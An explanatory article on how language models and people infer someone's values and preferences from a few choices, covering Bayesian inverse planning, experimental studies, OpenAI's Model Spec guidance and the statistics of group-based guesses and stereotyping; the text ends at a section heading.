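# How language models infer a person's values from a few choices, and where they stereotype

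## What it means to infer a person's values from their choices

Value inference means estimating what a person cares about from what they say and do. People do this with one another all the time, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do it with their users. A model that books travel or gives advice usually has to act without a full statement of what the user wants. It works from the request, perhaps a few earlier choices, and anything else in the conversation.

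Suppose a travel assistant has twice found a user a direct flight at 6:40 a.m. for $310 and a slower one, with a stop, at 11:15 for $190, and the user booked the slower flight both times. For the user's third trip, the cheap flight leaves at dawn and the expensive one at noon. The booking history fits three explanations. The assistant should put the dawn flight first if the user was saving money, but the noon flight first if the user dislikes early departures. The user may also have chosen the cheaper flights because an employer won't reimburse any fare above $250, in which case the bookings reflect the employer's rules and show very little about the user.

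### Values and preferences

A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as tea over coffee. A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as honesty or security. Some preferences express values, while others are only tastes. Someone may take the cheap flight because they think waste is wrong, and the same conviction will affect how they shop, cook and heat the house. Someone else may take a later flight because they hate waking up to an alarm, which reveals little about what they would choose in other situations.

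The distinction matters because a value carries over to new situations and a taste mostly does not. If a person chooses the 11:15 because they dislike mornings, an assistant that infers they value thrift will go on to recommend cheap hotels, insurance and restaurants when they would gladly have paid for better. If the person does value thrift and the assistant infers only that they like the 11:15, it will have no basis for recommending a hotel.

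Economists have long used a simpler picture, revealed preference, in which an observer can work out what people prefer, and measure how much they prefer it, directly from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that much of machine learning has adopted this picture. Recommender systems, for example, commonly treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one the user finds most rewarding. They object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and that a ranking of options leaves out those reasons. It also leaves out the meaning of the words people use to judge their own choices. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same purchase, so a list of purchases can't capture the distinction that matters to someone who wants to be thrifty and dreads being stingy.

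People do not always have a fixed rate at which they trade one value against another. A user may care about both money and time with family without ever having decided how many dollars an evening at home is worth. An observer who calculates that rate from two bookings will get a number, but it may not match anything in the user's mind.

### Why a few choices fit many sets of values

Even if the economists' picture is right, values are hard to infer from choices because people do not choose perfectly. Researchers usually assume that a person tends to pick the better option and sometimes errs at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption is too generous, since psychologists have found that people err in systematic ways, such as settling for the first acceptable option or being swayed by how a choice is framed. If the booking site sorted its results by price, the user may have clicked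 the top result twice, and the pattern would then partly reflect the site's design.

An observer could try to learn a person's biases and preferences together, from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing how this can fail. Any stretch of behaviour fits a person who pursues their preferences fairly well, but it fits equally well a person with the opposite preferences who is reliably bad at pursuing them. Favouring the simpler explanation does not tell the two apart. The flight booker's choices, for example, are consistent with wanting expensive dawn departures and repeatedly failing to buy them. An observer can reject that explanation only because they already believe that people mostly go after what they want.

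In Bayesian inference, the standard account of inferring preferences from choices, the prior is what an observer believes about a person before seeing the person's behaviour. The likelihood is how probable the observed choice would be if the person had a given set of preferences. The posterior is what the observer should believe after combining the two. An explanation becomes more credible when the observed choice was more probable under it than under the alternatives.

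In the flight case, no explanation has that advantage. Suppose that of every 100 customers of this assistant, 60 watch fares, 30 avoid early departures and 10 travel under an employer's cap, and that all of them would have made the same two bookings. The likelihood is then equal for all three explanations, so the posterior stays at the prior of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the assistant tells the user "you like to save money", that conclusion comes from the prior about customers in general and not from the user's bookings. Ten more bookings of the same kind would not help. One booking in which the user paid $90 extra to leave at noon instead of dawn would help a great deal, because people who hate early starts often do that and people who watch fares rarely do.

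How much an observer learns about a person's values depends less on the number of choices seen than on whether those choices distinguish between rival explanations. Everyday choices often don't, because price, timing, comfort and convenience tend to vary together.

### How a language model forms a user model

A user model is whatever a language model represents, in words or internally, about the user. It can develop in training without engineers building it as a separate part. Language models are trained to predict text, and what people write next depends on who they are and what they want, so a model that represents these things predicts better.

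The most direct source of information is the prompt, the text the model receives: the user's request, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and any instructions from the company that runs the product. If the user writes "I don't mind a stop if it saves money", that largely solves the puzzle of the two bookings. Such a statement is individual evidence, which is information about what this person said or chose rather than which groups they belong to.

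Products increasingly add stored memory and profiles. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT, released in May, that draws on past chats, uploaded files and, if connected, the user's Gmail account. OpenAI argues that people will not have to repeat themselves as often. The company also added a control that shows users some of the context behind a personalised answer, and users can delete or correct outdated memories. Because the control shows only some of the context, users can correct only the assumptions they can see.

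It also matters what a model saves to memory. A note such as "booked the 11:15 with a stop, twice" preserves the evidence. If the model instead writes "prefers cheap flights", it saves only a conclusion, and six months later nothing in the note will show that it began as a guess. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, a model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations and keep what the user actually said separate from what the model inferred, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article that works from the document's text.

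Users also give cues unintentionally. A user who asks about hostel dormitories and student railcards hints at an age, a budget and probably a country. Spelling, slang and formality can give similar hints. Cues from topic and phrasing often suggest a group the person belongs to, and the model then infers the person's values from what it associates with that group. Stereotyping is giving a group's supposed typical features more weight in judging a person than the evidence warrants. It may be reasonable to guess that a student is probably short of money before the student has booked anything, but it is less reasonable to keep that guess after the student has paid extra for comfort three times.

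This usually happens through in-context inference, in which the model draws conclusions from the text of the current prompt or conversation without any change to its weights, the numerical settings fixed by training. The two bookings change the model's next recommendation only while they are in the prompt. Stored memory typically works by putting old information back into the prompt, so a model that seems to have known a user for a year may be reading a page of notes about them each time, with no memory of having read it before.

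The prior comes largely from training. The model has learned from a great deal of writing about what students, pensioners or business travellers are like, some of it accurate and some of it cliché, and it applies this to users it has never met. When its guess about a user is wrong, the fault may lie in the prior, in a failure to learn from the user's own choices, or in how certain the model was. Certainty is judged by calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often its guesses are right. An assistant that gives the money explanation a 60 per cent chance may be well calibrated even if it is wrong about this particular user, but one that gives it 95 per cent from the same two bookings almost certainly is not.

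### Two instruments for measuring values

To check whether a model has guessed someone's values correctly, researchers need an independent record of those values. Two social science instruments supply much of it.

In the World Values Survey, interviewers ask people in many countries the same questions about their social, moral, religious and political values. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the survey into a test for language models. They rewrote 253 of its questions as statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". If someone answered "very secure" to "Could you tell me how secure you feel these days?", the statement is "I feel very secure these days". This gave them an average of 242 statements for each of some 93,000 real people in more than 70 countries. A further 31 questions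 cover demographics. Researchers can show a model some of one person's answers and ask it to predict the rest.

The survey suits this purpose because it records individuals' answers. Earlier work with language models had mostly used it to compare groups, and Jiang and colleagues warn that sorting people by demographics, personality or culture risks stereotyping them. The number of possible combinations of answers to their 253 questions has 140 digits. Real answers cluster, though. For example, someone who prays daily is unlikely to deny that God exists. Without this clustering, a model would have no chance of predicting one answer from others.

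The survey is a limited measure of values. Some items measure feelings, such as feeling secure, or beliefs, such as doubting life after death. These may go along with values but aren't strictly values themselves. A model could do well on such items by knowing which opinions tend to occur together, with little understanding of what matters to the person. The survey also records what people tell an interviewer, which can differ from what they choose, as when someone sincerely praises thrift but flies business class. Predicting survey answers well is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model can infer values from choices like the two bookings.

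The second instrument grew out of the theory of basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. Schwartz defines values much as above, as broad goals that matter across situations and guide a person's life. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as security and stimulation, conflict. One of his questionnaires gives short descriptions of imaginary people and asks respondents how much each one resembles them. Because some respondents agree with nearly everything, researchers usually compare a person's rating of each value with that person's average rating.

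The circle is useful for inference because knowing one of a person's values helps predict the others. Good evidence that a user values security is also some evidence that the user respects tradition and doesn't care much about novelty. It is only some evidence because the pattern holds across many people, and any one of them may be an exception.

Thrift is not one of the ten values, though. The user who chose the $190 fare to save money might be saving for hard times (security), to send money to a parent (benevolence) or to travel more (stimulation). So even an assistant that correctly inferred that the user wanted to save money would have identified a preference, but not the value behind it.

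### Why it matters in practice

Companies now want their models to make this kind of guess. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI argues that models must "understand human intentions and values" to use good judgment where their instructions run out. It reorganised the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains this as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). On this view, a model following an instruction has to work out what the person is trying to achieve, not just read the words literally.

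OpenAI also warns against presuming to know what a user wants. In a passage that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it criticises models that follow instructions only to the letter, then the model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so puts its own judgment in place of the user's. A model may raise considerations that the user might care about on reflection, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. Under a related rule, users can ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but, as Newsroom America reports, a model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

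In one of OpenAI's examples, which 日本時事新聞 describes, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation either to place the order as if the earlier request had never happened or to refuse outright. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

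That seems right, but the case is rather easy. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The lava cake user had told the model their goal, but the user with the two cheap flights never has, so an assistant would have to guess the goal before it could notice that a new request went against it.

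## Theory: how people infer goals and preferences from what others do

Someone who orders the only lunch box with an aubergine sandwich probably likes aubergine. If that box is also the only one with a cookie, they may have ordered it only for the cookie. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) use this example in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* to show that what a choice reveals about someone's preferences depends on the other options.

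According to the leading account, inverse planning, people work back from an action to the goals or preferences that would make it sensible. The account is mathematical, so researchers can calculate how much a particular choice should change an observer's beliefs and compare the result with what people or language models conclude.

### The forward model and how to run it backwards

The observer starts with a forward model, an account of how a person with known preferences would choose. The model represents preferences as utilities, numbers for how much the person wants each thing. In the simplest version, the utility of an option that contains several things is the sum of their utilities. The person tends to choose the option with the highest total, but not always.

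The usual formula for this tendency is the Luce choice rule, named after the psychologist who published it in 1959. Computer scientists call it softmax:

P(choose option j) = exp(βUⱼ) / [exp(βU₁) + exp(βU₂) + … + exp(βUₙ)]

Uⱼ is the total utility of option j, n is the number of options, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Only differences in utility matter, so adding the same amount to every option's utility doesn't change the probabilities.

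The noise parameter, β, sets how closely choices follow utilities. When β is 0, the person picks at random. As β rises, they choose the best option more reliably. The randomness can reflect carelessness, but Jern and colleagues include it to allow for factors the observer can't see, such as a wish for variety or a worry about calories.

Bayes' rule then runs the forward model backwards:

P(u | choice) = P(choice | u) × P(u) / P(choice)

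Here u is one possible set of utilities. P(u) is the prior, P(choice | u) is the likelihood, which comes from the Luce rule, and P(u | choice) is the posterior. The denominator, P(choice), is the probability of the choice averaged over all the preferences the person might have. If almost anyone would have made the same choice, the likelihood is close to this average for every u, so the observer learns almost nothing.

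### A worked example

Suppose each kind of sweet in a shop is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 to a customer, and β is 1. The customer chooses a bag containing only sweet X over another bag. If X is worth 2 and the other bag is worth 0, the probability of this choice is exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(0)] = 7.389 / 8.389, or about 0.881. The same formula gives the probability in the other cases.

| Total worth of the other bag | Chance of taking X if X is worth 2 | Chance of taking X if X is worth 0 |
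|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

If the other bag holds only sweet A, that bag is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. A customer who likes X takes the bag with X with probability (0.881 + 0.500) / 2 = 0.690, and one who doesn't like X takes it with probability (0.500 + 0.119) / 2 = 0.310. The two kinds of customer were equally likely at the start, so when a customer takes the bag with X, the probability that X is worth 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.690 / (0.690 + 0.310) = 0.69.

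Now suppose the other bag holds both A and B. Its total is 0 a quarter of the time, 2 half of the time and 4 a quarter of the time.

- If X is worth 2, the chance of taking it is ¼ × 0.881 + ½ × 0.500 + ¼ × 0.119 = 0.500.
- If X is worth 0, the chance is ¼ × 0.500 + ½ × 0.119 + ¼ × 0.018 = 0.189.

The posterior is 0.500 / (0.500 + 0.189) = 0.73, compared with 0.69 when the customer gives up one sweet instead of two. The gain is small because the observer doesn't know that A and B were worth anything to this customer, and the choice is itself some evidence that they weren't.

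The probability depends on how the items are bagged. If X, A and B come in three separate bags, choosing X raises it to 0.77, because a customer who likes none of them would pick X by chance only a third of the time. If the customer takes a bag with both X and A and leaves B, it rises only to 0.62, because the customer may have wanted A. If every bag contains X, it stays at 0.50.

The inference also depends on the noise parameter, β. For the simple choice of X over A, the posterior is 0.62 when β is 0.5, 0.69 when it is 1 and 0.74 when it is 2. An observer who thinks people choose more carefully than they do will be too sure of what a casual pick shows. With β at 1, seeing the customer choose X over A a second time raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.80, because the customer is less likely to pick X by chance twice than once. Repetition helps here, unlike in the flight example, because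 the first choice already favoured one explanation over the other.

An observer who sees only choices can't separate β from the strength of a preference. Doubling every utility has the same effect in the formula as doubling β, so a decisive person with mild preferences behaves just like an erratic person with strong ones.

### Do people's inferences follow the formula?

Jern and colleagues gave 85 undergraduates a set of 47 cards, each showing one choice between bags of sweets. Coloured rectangles represented the different kinds of sweet, and the chosen bag always included sweet X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a preference for X. For about half of the students, the items were instead electric shocks to different parts of the body, and they ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

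With sweets, the students' average ranking correlated 0.98 with the model's, where 1 would mean an identical order. The students put cards on which every bag contained X near the bottom. Above those, in ascending order, they put taking X and A over B, X over A, and X over A and B in separate bags, which matches the order in the worked example. They put the card on which someone took X and passed up four other single sweets at the top.

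With shocks, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether the model scored X by its expected utility or by the chance that X was the most tolerable shock.

Jern and colleagues also tried using only part of the formula. When they ranked the cards by how probable each choice would be for someone who liked X best, the correlation for sweets was −0.51. This ignores other explanations for the choice, such as there being only one bag to take. Ranking the cards by how surprising each choice was did better, at 0.74, but it fails when all the bags contain X. Picking one bag out of four is then fairly surprising but reveals nothing about X. The students' rankings made sense only if the students were weighing how well a preference for X explained the choice against how likely the choice was anyway.

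The 0.98 is a correlation with an average, and averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. In the shock condition, a rule based on a single feature of the cards, such as the number of options passed up, fitted 21 of 39 students better than the Bayesian model did. These rules had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the students' answers but fitted nothing in the Bayesian model. The best feature also varied from student to student. Still, some of these students may have been using a shortcut. The evidence for the model is stronger with sweets, where even rules with ten fitted features fitted 13 of 41 students worse than the model did.

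The results for sweets also don't depend much on the exact choice rule. A version of the model in which choice probabilities rise linearly with utility correlated 0.96 with the rankings for sweets, but only 0.71 with those for shocks. The experiment is good evidence that people reason backwards from choices to preferences, but weaker evidence that they assume a softmax choice rule when they do so.

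In a second experiment, 160 people online compared choices made by two different people. Earlier psychologists had proposed two rules of thumb. A choice is stronger evidence that someone likes a particular sweet, X, when the chosen option contains little else, and when the person gave up more to get it. The rules conflict when one person chooses a bag containing X and A over two bags of two sweets each, while another chooses a bag containing only X over two bags of one sweet each. Newtson's original 1974 study found that people saw the second choice as better evidence of liking X, but the rules could not explain why. The Bayesian model predicts this judgment, and the new participants made it too.

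A third experiment, with 30 people, tested whether observers expect others to choose perfectly. If they did, seeing someone repeat a choice would give them no new evidence. The participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence than single ones, as they should if they think a single choice might be a fluke.

### Reading goals from movement

People usually take a series of actions to reach a goal, and an observer may want to guess the goal before they reach it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) studied this in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, using animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told 16 participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied in the dot's route, the position of one goal and whether the wall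 in the middle had a gap.

In their forward model, every step carries a penalty, so the alien tends to take the shortest route to its goal, with some noise. As in the earlier inversion, the probability of a goal given the path so far is proportional to the probability of that path given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal.

Participants inferred the alien's goal from the route it hadn't taken as well as the direction it moved, much as Jern's students used the bags the customer had left behind. When the wall was solid, an alien going around it could be heading for goal A or goal B, because the two routes started out the same. When the wall had a gap, an alien that wanted B would have gone straight through, so participants who saw it go around rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

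Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. The version in which the alien could change goals correlated 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for the version with a single fixed goal. But a very simple rule, that the alien wants whatever it most recently moved towards, correlated 0.96, so full inverse planning was hardly needed for most of the animations. The simple rule failed mainly when the latest step was ambiguous but an earlier detour revealed the goal.

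Two further experiments distinguished between the accounts better. When participants saw a longer path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point, the changing-goal model scored 0.95 and the simple rule 0.91. In the last experiment, 23 participants watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. If the alien kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, people concluded that it meant to go there. A model that allowed for stops along the way correlated 0.96 with their predictions, compared with 0.54 for an adapted version of the simple rule.

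This is the study's strongest evidence for inverse planning, but the changing-goal model, which had performed best in the first two experiments, also scored only 0.54 here. Baker and colleagues suspect that people choose whichever kind of goal best fits what they are watching. That is plausible, but a theory is easier to fit when the researcher can choose the kind of goal for each experiment.

### What children infer

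The ability appears early. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) applied a model with the same choice rule to several experiments on young children, most of which other teams had run. In one, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys, then picked which of three toys they thought the puppet liked. They did the task twice, with different objects each time.

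When the box held only red discs, the children chose the disc 0.96 times out of 2 on average. When half of the toys were discs, they chose it 1.29 times, and when only 18% were, 1.67 times. The squirrel puppet drew five discs in a row in each case, but a squirrel with no preference would do so about once in 32 tries from the half-and-half box and once in roughly 5,300 from the 18% box. The children could tell, without calculating these odds, that the squirrel drawing from the 18% box probably wanted discs.

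Four-year-olds can also judge how strong a preference is. In another experiment, a puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over C seven times out of ten. The puppet had chosen B more times in total, yet 86% of the children thought it liked A better than B. This agrees with the model, in which many choices make it more certain that a preference exists, but only consistent choices show that it is strong. Lucas and colleagues count this result as a prediction of the model, whereas they already knew the results of the older experiments when they used the model to explain them.

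Younger children sometimes don't treat preferences as personal. In a 1997 experiment, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked the child for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds, compared with 69% of those from 18-month-olds. The younger ones mostly offered the crackers they liked themselves.

Lucas and colleagues suggest that this mistake may be reasonable given how little the younger children have seen. A child might believe that everyone has the same tastes, or that each person has their own. The first belief is simpler, and it works well enough in a family where people mostly like the same foods. The second explains enough to be worth adopting only after the child has seen many small differences in taste. On this account, the 14-month-old sees the evidence about the adult but gives it little weight because of a prior about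 people in general. But when both beliefs started out equally likely, the simulations predicted that offers of crackers would first rise and then fall, which did not happen in the experiment. The predictions were closer to the results when the researchers gave the simpler belief a prior of 0.9.

Children also limit how far they extend what they have learned. If two-year-olds find that an adult shares their taste in toys, they are more likely to trust that adult's opinion of a new toy than of a new food.

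### People who plan badly

The Luce rule treats mistakes as random, but many have causes. Someone may act on a false belief, look only a few steps ahead or give in to immediate temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman list all three among the ways people depart from roughly optimal choice. The last is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give so much extra weight to the present that they abandon their own plans. Suppose a man wants to save for a holiday but orders a takeaway every evening. An observer who expects only random errors will wrongly conclude that he values takeaways more than the holiday, and will become more certain with every order.

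One remedy is to include the cause of the mistakes in the forward model. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who looks for a plan within a limited search budget, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. The budget varies at random, so the person sometimes looks far ahead and sometimes barely at all. To infer the goal, a computer keeps many guesses about what the goal and current plan are, extends each guess as it observes new actions and drops those that no longer match the person's actions.

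In one example, someone in a maze of locked doors wants a blue gem. They use their only key to get closer to it, not realizing they should have collected two more keys first, and get stuck. A method that assumes every goal is achievable can't explain this. The researchers' method infers that the person wanted the blue gem but planned badly. In tests across several kinds of planning problem, it outperformed a standard Bayesian method and often needed far less computation.

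An assistant needs this ability because people tend to need help when their actions don't achieve their goals. But the method works only if the observer assumes the right kind of mistake. For example, an observer who expects short-sightedness will still misread someone who acted on false information.

### How quickly someone decides

A choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Someone who likes A twice as much as B and someone who likes it ten times as much will usually both take A. But the second person will probably decide faster, because people tend to hesitate between options they like about equally.

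Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, tested whether observers can infer someone's preferences from how quickly they decide. They recorded 16 people choosing how to divide points between themselves and someone else, which showed how selfish or generous each one was. Another 46 people then watched 12 decisions by each of the 16 and estimated that person's preferred division. Depending on the condition, they saw the choices, the time each decision took, both or neither.

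| What the observers saw | Correlation of their final estimates with the true preference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 (not statistically significant) |
| Speed only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Choices and speed | 0.84 |

People can therefore learn something from speed alone, but they gained nothing from it once they could see the choices. They also learned much less from speed than an ideal Bayesian observer would have, even though the information was available. When the researchers used a computer to estimate the 16 people's preferences from speed alone, those estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with estimates from choices alone.

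Before seeing any decisions, the observers tended to assume that the other person was like themselves. Their average estimates correlated 0.56 with their own preferences when they saw neither choices nor speed, 0.31 when they saw only choices, and 0.27 when they saw both. They used themselves as a prior and relied on it less as they learned about the other person, which is broadly consistent with Bayes' rule.

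### What if people don't choose this way?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, among others, object that real people are not noisily rational. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 9,831 problems in which people chose between two gambles, their choices correlated only 0.48 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. This probably overstates how irrational people are, because someone who prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $110 may just dislike risk. But psychologists have documented many departures from rationality that are harder to justify.

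Defenders can reply that inverse planning is a theory about observers. It requires only that people expect others to choose fairly sensibly, and the experiments support that. Liu and colleagues likewise say that people don't always choose rationally themselves but interpret other people's behaviour as if it were rational. They slightly overstate this when they say that Jern's participants attributed almost perfect rationality to others, since the third experiment found that observers allow for some chance in other people's choices.

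The reply defends the theory as an account of how people reason, but it doesn't show that their inferences are right. The people on Jern's cards were imaginary and had no true preferences, so the 0.98 measures how closely the students agreed with the model, not whether either was correct. The study of decision speed is more useful here, because the 16 people were real and observers who saw their choices estimated their preferences well.

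Lucas and colleagues defend the choice rule more modestly, accepting that it does not describe people accurately in all conditions but arguing that it gives a very good first guess at what someone wants. The rule is less reliable when some options are near duplicates. In a standard example, a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If the commuter keeps driving, an observer using the Luce rule would count the blue bus as a separate option turned down, and wrongly conclude that the commuter likes driving more than before. Adding up the utilities of separate items can also fail, since a disc is worth little without a player. Jern and colleagues point out that researchers can replace either assumption and keep the rest of the method.

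### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A deeper objection, already seen with the flight bookings, is that behaviour consistent with one set of preferences is also consistent with the opposite set, pursued badly. In the formula, this means that β could be negative. If β were −1, the customer would tend to take what they like least, and choosing X over A would lower the probability that X is worth 2 from 0.50 to 0.31. An observer who thought β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely would stay at 0.50, even after watching a thousand more choices between single sweets.

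Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the general proof in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills and biases. Together they produce the policy, p(R) = π, which is what the person does in each situation and is all that the observer sees.

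Even if the observer knows π completely, every reward function R fits it, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. Some of these explanations are absurd. The person might want nothing and follow a fixed script. They might want, at each moment, exactly what they are doing. Or they might hate everything they do and always fail to avoid it.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest one makes the problem worse. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The absurd explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as possible. A sensible explanation is longer because it also separates what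 the person wants from the ways they go wrong. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few instructions to the program, so preferring simplicity can't rule out the opposite preferences either.

An observer who acts on a person's behalf without making assumptions about the planner could make a serious mistake. Whatever the observer does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

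The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the basic proof because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their conclusion fails in some contrived languages. They defend it for "reasonable" ones, a term nobody has defined precisely. The basic result needs no such assumption, and it holds however much behaviour is observed.

They think an observer can still infer preferences, but only with what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that the observer cannot get from behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Jern's experiment shows the effect of one. Students who thought the cards showed sweets ranked many of the cards quite differently from students who thought they showed shocks. The rankings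 differed, although the pattern of choices was identical, because the students knew that people generally want sweets and want to avoid shocks.

We don't yet know whether training on human writing has taught language models the same assumptions that people use to infer preferences from behaviour. Asking the user helps a great deal in practice, but an answer is also behaviour, and the model still has to assume that the person is sincere and knows what they want.

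### How much the experiments show about real life

The tasks are also artificial. Sweets in coloured bags and dots in mazes leave out most of what makes people hard to understand. Baker and colleagues reply that moving through a maze has a lot in common with more natural tasks, and that the same mathematics covers games, cooking and situations where people don't know all the facts. This shows that the theory could apply to these cases, but not that people reason this way in them. Liu and colleagues accept that results from such abstract tasks may not carry over to real contexts.

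The gap is even wider for values, because these experiments study tastes, such as liking one sweet more than another, and short-term goals, such as the alien's, which lasts only as long as the journey. Observers in these experiments never have to infer that someone cares about honesty or security and then predict what that person will do in an unfamiliar situation. The research on two-year-olds comes closest, because it tests whether a preference carries over to new objects, but those objects are still toys and food.

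The experiments also provide little evidence about where priors come from. Jern and colleagues deliberately gave participants no reason to expect any sweet to be more popular than another, and left for later work the question of whether people adjust for such expectations as Bayes' rule requires. In ordinary life, observers nearly always have expectations, including some about the groups a person seems to belong to. They may also start from their own opinions and be slow to set them aside. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, who found that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their guesses about what other voters thought of the same candidates, even when those voters had voted differently.

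## Theory: when a group average is a sound first guess and when it is stereotyping

A travel assistant can reasonably start by guessing that a student is short of money, as long as it drops the guess if the student keeps paying extra for comfort. Bayes' rule shows how quickly it should drop it.

Group membership is often evidence about a person's preferences, and *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) gives two reasons. Some groups, such as activist organisations and hobby clubs, exist because their members already share a value or a taste. In other groups, people grow more alike because they want to fit in. Knowing a person's group therefore often helps an observer predict their choices, but how much it helps depends on the choice. Knowing that a stranger is vegan helps a lot in guessing what they will order for dinner, but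 hardly at all in guessing which film they will watch afterwards.

### How an estimate shrinks towards the group

Suppose we score how much price matters to travellers from 0 to 10, and students average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of them score between 5 and 9. One student then pays extra for a comfortable flight. On its own, that booking would suggest a score of 3. But a single booking is an unreliable measure, because the student may have been ill that day or a parent may have paid. Suppose this noise also has a standard deviation of 2.

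If the scores and the noise both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = w × (average of the observations) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

w = n / (n + noise² / spread²)

Here n is the number of observations and w is the weight on the person's own behaviour. The noise and the spread are equal in this example, so w is n / (n + 1). After one booking, w is a half and the estimate is ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5.0. After four bookings that each suggest a 3, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.8. Statisticians call this pull towards the group mean "shrinkage". It weakens with every booking but never disappears.

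The pull also depends on how alike the group's members are. If students had a spread of 4 instead of 2, a single booking would bring the estimate down to 3.8, because the group mean would be a poor guide to any one student. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If the same parent paid for all four flights, the four bookings would provide little more evidence than one.

### Four ways to get it wrong

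Several faults can lead an observer to stereotype. The table shows the estimates for the same student, whose bookings always suggest a 3.

| Observer | No bookings | 1 booking | 4 bookings | 16 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Thinks the group mean is 9 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Thinks the group's spread is 1 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Ignores the person's bookings | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
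| Correct, when the user is only 70% likely to be a student | 6.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Treats that 70% guess as certain | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

An exaggerated group mean distorts early estimates the most. The observer who starts from 9 guesses two points too high at first, but only 0.4 points too high after four bookings.

An observer who believes students are more alike than they are does worse in the long run, despite starting from the right mean. After four bookings, this observer's estimate is still 5.0, which the correct observer reached after one. This observer is also too confident, and calculates a remaining spread of 0.7 instead of 0.9. An observer who ignores the bookings stays at 7 however many there are.

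In the last two rows, the user never mentioned being a student, but the assistant guessed it with 70% confidence from a question about hostels. Suppose that a user who isn't a student belongs to a group of working travellers with a mean of 4 and the same spread. The right starting point is then 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1. The bookings should also change the guess about the group. After four bookings, the chance that the user is a student falls to about 34%, because a working traveller is more likely to book this way. An observer who treated the guess as certain could not make that correction.

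These faults need different fixes, but a researcher can rarely tell from one answer which one is present. Someone who saw only the estimate of 5.0 after four bookings could not tell whether the observer thought all students were alike or had read only the first booking.

### Why similar guesses do not prove stereotyping

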